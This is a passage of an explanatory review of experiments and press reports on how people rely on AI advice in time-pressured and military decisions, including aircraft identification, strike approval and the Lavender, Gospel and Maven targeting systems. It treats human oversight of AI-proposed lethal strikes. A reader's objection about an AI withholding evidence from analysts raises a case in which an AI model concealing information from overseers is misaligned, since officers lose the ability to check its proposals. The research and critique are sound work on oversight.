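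Another possible reason is that hurried people keep whatever answer is already in place. If so, a short deadline should increase reliance when the adviser answers first and reduce it when the person does. Results in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) are consistent with the second prediction. Participants answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, and they followed it more when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of shortening the time for the first look depended on the task.

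Swaroop's results fit less well with the idea that people under time pressure simply keep the existing answer. Time pressure made participants follow bad advice more often, by 18 percentage points when the AI answered first and by 8 when the participant did. If they had only been keeping the existing answer, they would have followed bad advice less often in the second case. But the timers also hurried participants' first answers, so they may have been less confident in those answers.

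Experiments without a deadline confirm that it matters whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants' guilt and found that a wrong AI assessment reduced accuracy more when it came before their own judgement. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that people followed advice less when they saw it only after giving a conflicting answer. They rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, and overall performance did not improve. Asking operators to answer first is therefore not a simple solution to automation bias, especially when the extra step uses up part of the deadline.

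A third possibility, with the least support here, is that people under time pressure cannot read the adviser's explanation. Swaroop's AI always explained its recommendation by naming a symptom that participants could check, so we can't tell from the experiment what the explanation contributed. Tatasciore and Loft wanted to know whether more information about the automation would offset time pressure, but we can't tell from the drop in detected errors alone whether participants didn't read the explanations or didn't check the evidence.

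### Human advisers and vetoes

A deadline could affect trust in software and in human experts differently. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* reports that people judging X-rays for fractures spent longer on advice labelled as an algorithm's than on advice labelled as a human's, even when the human was an expert radiologist. In the researchers' model, the extra time reflects greater caution. Under a short deadline, people might have to give up that caution, which would narrow the difference in how they treat the two kinds of advice.

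In the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) had 74 people judge patterns resembling QR codes, with either enough time or too little. They received advice from either an AI or a human, and it was right 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, participants tended to go against the AI's advice when it was right 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced this aversion but did not make them rely more on the AI's advice when it was right 80% of the time. With a human adviser, time pressure increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time.

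If the task had only two possible answers, it was a mistake to lean against advice that was right 60% of the time, so the deadline made people's response to the weaker AI more sensible. Van Rossum's analysis also suggests that advice worked mainly by biasing participants toward one answer before they weighed the evidence. This fits the idea that people under pressure tend to keep an answer that is already in place.

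*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, another student thesis, found no effect of the type of adviser, the time limit or their combination on how often people took advice about financial risks. But the time limit always came in the second half of the experiment, so practice or tiredness could have hidden its effect. Neither thesis involved a rescue or an attack, and together they are weak evidence about whether emergencies make people prefer machines.

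None of these experiments varied both the deadline and the right to veto. If people under pressure keep the existing answer, supervisors should rely on the adviser more as the deadline gets shorter, because the adviser's choice goes ahead unless they veto it. Some of this increase would happen without any change in judgement, because supervisors would run out of time more often. For example, if they ran out of time in 2% of missions with a 30-second deadline and 20% with a 7-second deadline, the share of the adviser's choices that go ahead could rise by up to 18 percentage points. An experiment would have to record these missed deadlines separately from cases in which a supervisor considered the choice and let it stand.

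## Identifying aircraft in seconds: a nine-country survey and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task, while most of the experiments on deadlines used faces, tissue samples or imaginary patients. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. About 9,000 adults in nine countries took part in 2022. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in 2025, so future officers can be compared with the public.

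### The task

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five images without a time limit and found out after each one whether they had been right. In the first five of the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 seconds, and the features were partly hidden. In the last five, they had 7 seconds, and one feature was completely hidden, so they could not always work out the right answer.

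After each first answer, a "team member" usually made a recommendation, which varied in three ways:

- It came from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions, or was still in testing.
- The recommendation was right or wrong.

In these eight conditions, participants read the advice and then chose again between "friendly" and "enemy". In the ninth, the control, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood. Participants always made the final decision, so the experiment covers only operational control. The time limit applied to the first answer, and neither paper on the experiment mentions one for the second.

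The nine conditions came up about equally often, so about half of the recommendations were wrong, even when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. With only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing. Participants did not know this, and it was reasonable for them to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. But the experiment cannot show whether people recognise a good adviser, because it did not include one.

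### How 9,000 people responded

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often for the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an analyst in training. The effects were small, however. A well-tested adviser, AI or human, raised the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points.

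One of their regressions is no evidence of a general preference for AI, although it seems to show a much larger effect, with AI advice raising switching by 4.5 percentage points. It includes about 10,000 control rounds, in which nobody could switch, and apparently counts them as rounds without AI in which the participant kept the first answer. If people had switched 23% of the time after both AI and human advice, this alone would have produced a gap of about 4.6 points.

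Switching was 3 to 4 points more common in the harder rounds. These had a deadline three seconds shorter, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of the shorter deadline alone is unknown.

People who did well in practice changed their answers less often. After AI advice, those with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence. It is a poor measure of skill, because the average was 2.65 out of 5 and guessing would give 2.5. Many high scorers were probably lucky, although the feedback may still have made them more confident.

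### Does knowing about AI lead to better decisions?

The main prediction was that reliance on AI would rise and then fall as people learned more about it. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it. Those who know a little would overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect. Those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

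To test this, Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background from quiz answers about AI, exposure to the subject and practical experience. The table gives the predicted switching rate after AI advice, holding other characteristics constant.

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
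| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the end of the combined index is weaker than it looks. The reported coefficients give 16% for someone with an index of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At 0.86 they give about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no AI background at all. They also put the peak at an index of about 0.42, and three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. On this curve, most people were still at the stage where more background goes with more switching. (The unadjusted averages peaked earlier, near the middle of the sample.)

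Under the theory, a switching rate of 20% is also supposed to show aversion to AI in a beginner but good judgement in an expert. The rate alone is not enough to tell these apart, because it combines switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one.

An appendix to the paper does separate them. It reports how often switching improved the answer when people switched after the advice had contradicted their first answer. Among people with low practice scores, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Someone who guessed first and then followed advice indiscriminately would score 50%, so this is better evidence for the theory than the curve is. But the result at the upper end probably depends on few people, because high scores on the index were rare.

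### Cadets against the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, invited 529 West Point cadets to do the task in May 2025, and 236 completed it. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations and received a few bonus points for taking part. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

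| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| AI background index (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switching rate, overall | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Switching rate, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Switching rate, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Switching rate, well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
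| Switching rate, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, a significant difference. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. If each decision is treated as independent, the results are consistent with anything from about 2 percentage points more switching for the human to 2.5 more for the AI, so a large preference for either is unlikely. Among the young members of the public, neither the type of adviser nor how well it had been tested had a significant effect.

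The paper's descriptive tables give much higher overall rates, 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets. The tables exclude the control rounds, but this explains little of the difference, since including them would only lower the rates to about 20% and 12%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the remaining gap. The lower figures might count only some of the changes, or divide them by too many rounds. Cadets switched about 40% less than the public in both sets of figures, so the discrepancy affects the estimates of how often each group changed its mind but not the comparison between them.

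Cadets and the public had about the same general trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on an index from 0 to 1. The paper reports this gap as highly significant, but the test counted each participant ten times, once per round. Counting each person once makes the result inconclusive. Despite their similar trust in AI, the two groups relied on advice to very different degrees.

The individual statements behind the index are more informative than the overall score, which hides the cadets' mixed attitudes. Among the public, the share who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans exceeded the share who disagreed by 27 percentage points. Among cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 7 points. This belief probably matters most when people decide whether to take advice. Cadets were also more worried than the public that AI is dangerous, but more likely to find it exciting and to see benefits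 in it.

### Why only disagreements count

Only advice that contradicts a person's first answer tests their reliance on it, because someone who keeps an answer the adviser confirmed may or may not have relied on the advice.

Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, so advice contradicted about half of the first answers, however good the participant was. But a person who is usually right disagrees mostly with wrong advice, and makes few mistakes that right advice could correct.

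Kahn and colleagues classified responses to AI advice in the easier rounds by whether the advice was right and whether participants followed it. They found automation bias (following wrong advice) in 9.0% of the public's rounds and 3.9% of the cadets', a significant difference. Algorithm aversion (rejecting right advice) was about equally common in both groups, at 45.1% and 44.4%. The researchers conclude that cadets are less likely than the public to accept wrong advice but no more willing to accept right advice, and that both groups reject right advice far more often than they accept wrong advice.

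The figures for aversion do not support this. The paper describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis covers 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets. Five easier rounds per person, with AI advice in four ninths of them, would give about 1,560 and 524. The analysis therefore seems to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A participant who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice.

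A cadet who is right 77% of the time, never switches when the AI agrees, and accepts every correction would still have an aversion rate of 38%. Out of 100 rounds, 50 come with right advice, and in about 38 of those the cadet already has the right answer and keeps it. A member of the public who is right 52% of the time and behaves the same way would have a rate of 26%. The two groups could therefore differ greatly even though both score about 45%.

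It is possible to estimate that difference roughly. Suppose that exactly half of the AI's advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as in practice:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice that contradicted a right answer | 35% | 10% |
| Followed right advice that contradicted a wrong answer | 20% | 49% |

On these assumptions, cadets were much better than the public at telling when to change their minds, and less averse to good advice. They could have done this just by noticing when they were unsure.

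These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The public's figures imply that when advice contradicted people's first answers, they followed wrong advice more often than right advice, which is hard to believe. If 65% of their first answers were right, they would have followed both kinds about 28% of the time, which is more plausible. The cadets' practice score, which was measured without a deadline, may overstate their accuracy in the experiment. At 60% accuracy, they would have followed 13% of the wrong advice that contradicted them and 28% of the right advice. The second figure could also change a lot if slightly more or less than half of the advice was right. Reanalyzing only the original answers where people and the advice disagreed would give the actual rates.

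Even then, keeping a wrong answer would not prove distrust of the algorithm, because, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the participant might just have been confident in the first answer. They also note that their design measures only errors in which people act on wrong advice, not those in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

Kahn and colleagues use Iran Air Flight 655, which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in July 1988 with some 290 people on board, to illustrate the danger of rejecting correct output. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this, citing CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre that Kahn co-wrote. The official account, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air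 Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this. The ship's sensors correctly showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending an ordinary transponder code. But according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". One crew member identified the plane as an F-14 fighter after receiving a signal that probably came from another aircraft, and another reported that it was descending while his own console showed a climb. The captain had less than a minute for the final decision. The crew disregarded correct data under extreme stress, but Aegis had not identified the plane as civilian. An article from the Stanley Center makes the opposite mistake, claiming that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, partly blames earlier decisions about how the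 software was developed.

### Did training make the difference?

The evidence that cadets follow wrong advice less often than the public is stronger than the evidence about aversion. Kahn and colleagues tested it again using only the easier rounds in which the AI was wrong. Their statistical model predicted that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are about double the earlier 3.9% and 9.0% because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right. The analysis included 870 rounds and adjusted for attitudes to AI, AI background, practice score, age and sex, but the original count for cadets was only 20 cases of automation bias.

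The researchers suggest that military education helps officers use AI appropriately, but admit that they cannot prove it. Defense One (2026) was less careful, reporting that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI's output. The researchers did not train anyone as part of the experiment. Every cadet had been through West Point and no one in the comparison group was selected for military training, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the training from other differences between the groups.

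Skill at identifying aircraft is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right, compared with 52% for the public. People who recognize the aircraft have good reason to keep their answers, even if they have learned nothing about AI. The regression adjusted for the practice score, but a score out of five is too crude to remove the influence of skill. Luck alone would produce roughly three quarters of the variation in the public's scores. The practice scores also weaken the original survey's defense of using the general public, which was that military personnel would have no particular advantage in identifying aircraft.

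AI background does not explain the result well either. In the regression, it had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that cadets are further along the curve towards good calibration, but the cadets' average index of 0.41 is almost exactly where switching peaks on the curve fitted to the 2022 data. If that curve applied to cadets, they should have switched more than the public, whose average index was 0.25. The comparison is inexact because the researchers changed how they calculated the index, giving knowledge more weight and adding the subject of a person's degree, but the curve still gives no reason to expect cadets to do better.

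Differences in attention might explain some of the gap between the public and the cadets. In rounds with wrong advice, a participant who clicked at random on both screens would start with the right answer half the time and switch away from it in half of those cases. Automation bias would then be recorded in 25% of these rounds, compared with 18.2% for the public. Commercial polling firms recruited the public, while the cadets were volunteers responding to their own course director about a subject close to their future jobs. If more of the public clicked carelessly, they would appear more biased towards automation without trusting it more. Counting how often people changed their answer after the advice agreed with it would help detect careless clicking, since there is seldom a good reason to do so.

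Fewer than half of the invited West Point cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than their classmates. The bonus points were worth only 0.1% of the course total, so they probably did little to persuade the others to take part.

The three years between the surveys are another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task had not changed and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. Yet they attribute some of the cadets' higher scores on the AI indices to greater exposure to AI tools since 2022. That exposure might also have shown young people surveyed in 2025 more AI mistakes and made them more careful. The groups also differed in nationality, since the public sample came from all nine countries, and the researchers did not adjust for country in the regression.

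A direct test would randomly assign some cadets to take a course on AI before the task and others to take it afterwards. Both groups would have passed the same selection and would be living in the same institution in the same year. If the cadets who had already taken the course rejected more wrong corrections and accepted at least as many right ones, the improvement could be attributed to the training. The task would still be labelling pictures of aircraft, which is very different from approving a strike, as serving soldiers did in an Israeli experiment.

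## Israeli soldiers judging strikes proposed by an AI or by intelligence officers

To approve a strike, an officer has to believe that the target is genuine and that hitting it is worth the harm to civilians nearby. Identifying an aircraft doesn't require the second judgement. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments in which Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments reconstructed the interface and functions of a real targeting system, and 2,015 people took part.

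Participants had operational control, deciding whether to approve a strike based on intelligence from the decision-support system or from human intelligence officers. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human officers, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed this difference. The paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and it mentions no time limit.

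The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that people might defer to an AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable. The results favour the second possibility. The West Point cadets, by contrast, made no clear distinction between AI and human advisers when identifying aircraft.

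Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, though he calls this "a single study with clear limitations". A lower approval rate for the AI does not by itself rule out automation bias. Suppose participants approve 80% of the strikes that officers propose and 70% of those that the AI proposes, but only half of each are justified. They would approve at least 20 unjustified strikes for every 100 the AI proposes. If they could have spotted those mistakes, they would show both automation bias and algorithm aversion.

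Approval also depends on how willing a person is to strike at all. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the paper's tables link higher approval to several traits, including vengefulness towards the adversary, conservative politics and being male. An officer with these traits might approve more of the AI's strikes than a colleague does, without trusting the AI any more.

### Why the gap might grow with civilian deaths

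Shereshevsky points to earlier findings that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. These findings describe the pattern but do not explain it. A small, constant difference in trust could be enough to produce it.

Suppose a strike has military value V if the target is genuine and no value if it is not. It harms civilians in either case, at a cost of C on the same scale. If p is the probability that the target is genuine, the strike is worthwhile on average only when pV > C, so p must be greater than C/V. (The law is less precise. It prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and leaves commanders broad discretion.)

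Suppose a participant thinks that human officers are right about 90% of targets and the AI about 80%. When C/V is 0.5, the participant approves both strikes. When more civilians are at risk and C/V is 0.85, the participant approves only the officers' strike, and at 0.95, neither. The participant trusts the AI equally in all three cases, but the difference in trust between the AI and the officers changes the decision only in the second. If this explanation is right, the gap in approval should shrink again at very high casualty levels, which an experiment could test.

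Fear of blame is another possible reason. In the Zurich drone experiment, participants held a human expert much more responsible than an AI. An officer can share the blame with a colleague who supplied bad intelligence, but may expect to carry most of it after following software. That prospect gets worse as the number of deaths rises.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a theory called "moral buffering", in which people hand hard decisions to a machine to protect themselves from guilt. If so, people should approve the AI's proposals more readily when many civilians are at risk, but the Israeli participants did the reverse. A survey is a weak test of the theory, however, because participants don't have to live with the deaths afterwards.

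Participants may also have seen weighing civilian lives as a moral task and doubted that software was fit for it. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants how likely each target is to be genuine. If participants rate both sources' targets as equally likely to be genuine but still approve fewer of the AI's strikes, doubts about its accuracy cannot be the reason.

### More evidence or a better explanation?

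According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion. The same reader commented that the scenarios in the second experiment contained three points of source data. Source data are evidence about the target, which is not quite the same as an explanation of how the system reached its recommendation, including which facts it used and how much weight it gave them. For example, an intercepted call from a house strengthens the case for a strike whether or not the software took the call into account.

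Extra evidence could narrow the gap even if nobody learns how the AI works. The participant who gives the officers a 90% chance of being right and the AI 80% starts with odds of 9:1 and 4:1. If each of the three facts is independent of the others and twice as likely to turn up when the target is genuine, together they multiply the odds by eight, to 72:1 for the officers and 32:1 for the AI. The probabilities rise to 98.6% and 97.0%, so the difference shrinks from ten percentage points to less than two, and both strikes now pass the 85% standard.

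To test the effect of explanation itself, researchers could give all participants the same facts and tell only half of them how the software had used those facts. Some of the targets should also be wrong, with facts that reveal the mistake. A useful explanation would then lower approval for the wrong targets and raise it for the right ones. Higher approval alone could mean that participants thought more carefully, as the abstract suggests, or that a few supporting details reassured them.

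If the gap appeared in the first experiment but not the second, differences between the two groups of participants could explain part of the change, unless the researchers randomly assigned people to the experiments.

Real source data may also help less than the data in a survey. Another reader of Schneier's blog objects that an analyst cannot tell whether an AI is withholding information. An officer might see three facts that support a strike and never learn a fourth, such as that a family has moved into the building.

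### Australian cadets who ignored the labels

Soldiers may give software little weight simply because they think they can see for themselves. In 2024, Dobos and colleagues tested 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner using a remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Participants watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and could shoot the person in each one, but the rules allowed this only after "positive identification" of hostile intent.

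In half of the scenarios, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the others, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, and others had right or wrong labels that imitated object-recognition software.

The labels made no significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted what they saw themselves over second-hand information. They also acknowledge that they had told participants the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

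Participants often misjudged what they saw in the cabin clips. The coefficients for the clearer version imply that they made the right decision about 93% of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they shot about seven in ten of the people with cameras. Participants ignored the labels, though a correct label could have prevented many of these mistakes. In the clearer clips with a gun or a phone, participants were right about 95% of the time, so a label could improve their accuracy only slightly.

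The study was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from correct labels. For the people with cameras, the 95% confidence interval is consistent with correct labels changing the success rate from 29% to anywhere between about 22% and 38%.

These results may not apply to the kind of decision the Israeli participants made. A gunner can look at the person on the screen, while an officer who approves a strike on a house usually has to rely on someone else's information about who is inside.

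### The oversight that US officers want

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, studied trust in military AI more directly. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he describes a survey of nearly 100 senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine scenarios about a war in which US forces used a new AI technology, and rated how much they would trust working with it. Nine features varied at random across the scenarios, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy and who oversaw it.

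Officers trusted the technology more when humans supervised it than when it was fully autonomous. They also trusted it more when it was precise, when it had a non-lethal purpose such as gathering intelligence, when it kept civilian casualties low, and when it was subject to international oversight. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology.

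Lushenko's comparison shows that officers want a human involved, but not whether they would rather approve each strike or hold a veto. It also did not include a human adviser, so lower trust in a lethal AI system is not evidence of algorithm aversion. An officer might be just as wary of a human unit with the same error rate.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Neither group was representative, and both rated descriptions of technologies without using them. An officer who prefers high precision in a survey may still have to use whatever system the army provides.

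### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Press reports about the war in Gaza describe officers who approved an AI's proposals almost automatically, which seems to contradict the Israeli experiment. The reports concern two systems. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes places to strike. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited it with greatly increasing the number of available targets in Gaza from 50 a year. The other, Lavender, reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants.

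Fortune (2024) summarises the main allegations about Lavender, which come from unnamed intelligence officers whom it could not verify. They said that Lavender's list at one point contained as many as 37,000 people, that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate, and that checks took seconds. If 90% accuracy means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

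The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from one source in the journalist Yuval Abraham's original report, which Longreads (2024) quotes. The source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Such a check would catch a woman on the list but not a man whom Lavender had misidentified. *Black Box Warfare* attributes the practice to "many operators", in a passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's post. Other officers also described checks lasting seconds, but their accounts do not make 20 seconds a measured average.

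The Israeli military denied much of this. In a statement quoted by The Conversation, it said that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and that the military does not use AI to identify militants. The dispute resumed in September 2026 with the film *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor write that testimony from those responsible shows that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The military replied in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions, and that strikes that meet a limit on civilian deaths are not automatically approved.

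Tal Mimran, who took part in such deliberations, gave a similar account to SIGNAL Media. He said that after a system locates a target, experts weigh the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the law. He described Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders can disregard.

Some of these accounts could both be true, since Mimran was talking about Gospel and the source who mentioned 20 seconds was talking about Lavender. An analyst might also spend 20 seconds confirming a name before other officers plan the strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two sides partly compatible and identifies the main open issue as whether anyone properly analyses the machine's output before it reaches the team that carries out the strike. RUSI, a British defence think tank, urged caution about the alleged capabilities, because a system that creates complete targets by itself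 would be far ahead of anything else in military use.

It is well established that Israel used software to help produce targets and that humans formally approved strikes. How long the checks took, how accurate Lavender was and how much weight officers gave its output are still disputed.

Even if the 20-second claim is accurate, it does not show that officers trusted Lavender. Abraham reported that the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, with no requirement to examine the raw intelligence. An officer who doubted the software could have followed it because the army had already decided its output was good enough. That officer would have relied on Lavender without trusting it much, which is compatible with the aversion in the experiment.

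### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military used a similar system against Iran in 2026. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. They combined Palantir's Maven, which gathers and analyses intelligence, with Anthropic's Claude to find and rank targets. The article's author, a former naval intelligence officer, argues that this was possible only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled staff. CSET also notes that, according to media reports, Maven was key to the campaign's pace.

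Maven's role is less clear in the worst known mistake, a US strike on a school in Minab. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the strike killed nearly 200 civilians and attributes it to faulty historical data, and therefore to human error. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who put the toll at 160, told Democracy Now! that it was unclear whether an AI had recommended the target and that outsiders have no good way to find out. Software could also pick a wrong target from faulty data as easily as a person could. Knowing where the error began would not show whether an officer had a realistic chance to catch it.

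At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can verify it, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first use of the AI system Maven in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the system had reduced it. The increase may have had other causes, such as a change in the number or type of strikes.

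None of these reports compares how often officers approved proposals from software and from people, so they cannot confirm or refute the Israeli experiment.

### From a survey to an operations room

An operations room differs from a survey in at least four ways that could change how officers treat an AI's proposals:

- Volume: The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or one every three and a half minutes, day and night. Many teams shared this work, but an officer who sees a long series of plausible proposals may stop looking for mistakes, as operators did in some of the earlier drone experiments.
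- Deadlines: Extra source data can help only officers who have time to read them. Israeli military sources told The Jerusalem Post that they made more mistakes involving civilians during a hostage rescue in June 2024, when a vehicle broke down and they had minutes to respond.
- Command pressure: A survey participant can reject every strike at no cost. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), an opinion piece, Sebastian Ben Daniel cites a newspaper account in which Prime Minister Netanyahu, hearing two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, demanded to know why it was not 5,000. Officers under such pressure may approve proposals that they would reject in an experiment.
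- Consequences: Real deaths could make officers more cautious, but danger to their own troops could make them approve more. Survey participants also know that researchers will examine their answers, and some may try to appear more careful than they would be on duty.

The first three differences would probably make officers rely more on the AI than the experiment suggests. Real consequences could increase or decrease their reliance.

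Officers who are more reluctant to approve AI proposals than human ones can still approve more AI strikes if the AI proposes enough of them. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If officers approved every human proposal but rejected half of the AI's, they would approve more than 9,000 AI strikes a year. Ben Daniel, a far harsher critic of the war, makes the related argument that a human signature on each strike is little indication of the scale of the killing.

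Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany have therefore considered stricter rules for AI-assisted strikes. The law could presume such a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians. A fixed threshold would not depend on how much the officer trusts the machine, as a requirement for human approval does, but someone would still have to estimate the number of civilians correctly.

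## Advisers that disagree about whether to kill

The Australian cadets ignored software that labelled what they could see for themselves, and the Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes when an AI had proposed them. People deferred far more in two experiments with a simulated armed drone, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). When a robot contradicted someone's identification of a target, the person usually changed their answer, although the robot's answers were random.

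### Eight images and a second opinion

Participants visited 12 destinations, some occupied by violent enemies and others by civilian allies. At each destination, they saw eight aerial images of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four images had a tick for enemies, and four had a tilde for allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as the participant wanted. Participants had to recall its symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

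A robot then agreed or disagreed. The researchers had programmed it to agree half the time, whatever the right answer was, so its advice was no better than chance. The participant answered again and gave a new confidence rating. After another comment from the robot, such as "Thank you for changing your mind", the participant decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether they had been right. They had operational control and no deadline, but only a limited time to look at the evidence.

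Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so never firing was not a safe choice.

The first experiment involved 135 undergraduates in a laboratory. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot, and the rest saw the same robot projected at the same height. The second involved 423 people in the United States, recruited online, whose average age was 42. Each saw one of three robots on screen: the humanoid, a box-like machine with cameras that spoke the same lines, or the same machine giving its verdicts in a text box.

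| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Strike decisions that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after agreement | +16.0 | +16.1 |
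| Change in confidence, answer kept despite disagreement | −9.5 | −8.4 |

Participants mostly changed their answer when they were unsure. In the laboratory, initial confidence averaged 49 among those who changed their answer after a disagreement and 66 among those who kept it. Confidence barely moved after a change, so participants seem to have followed the robot without being convinced by it. The online results were similar, except that confidence rose by four points after a change.

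In both experiments, participants were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that real operators might therefore resist bad advice to attack more than bad advice to hold fire.

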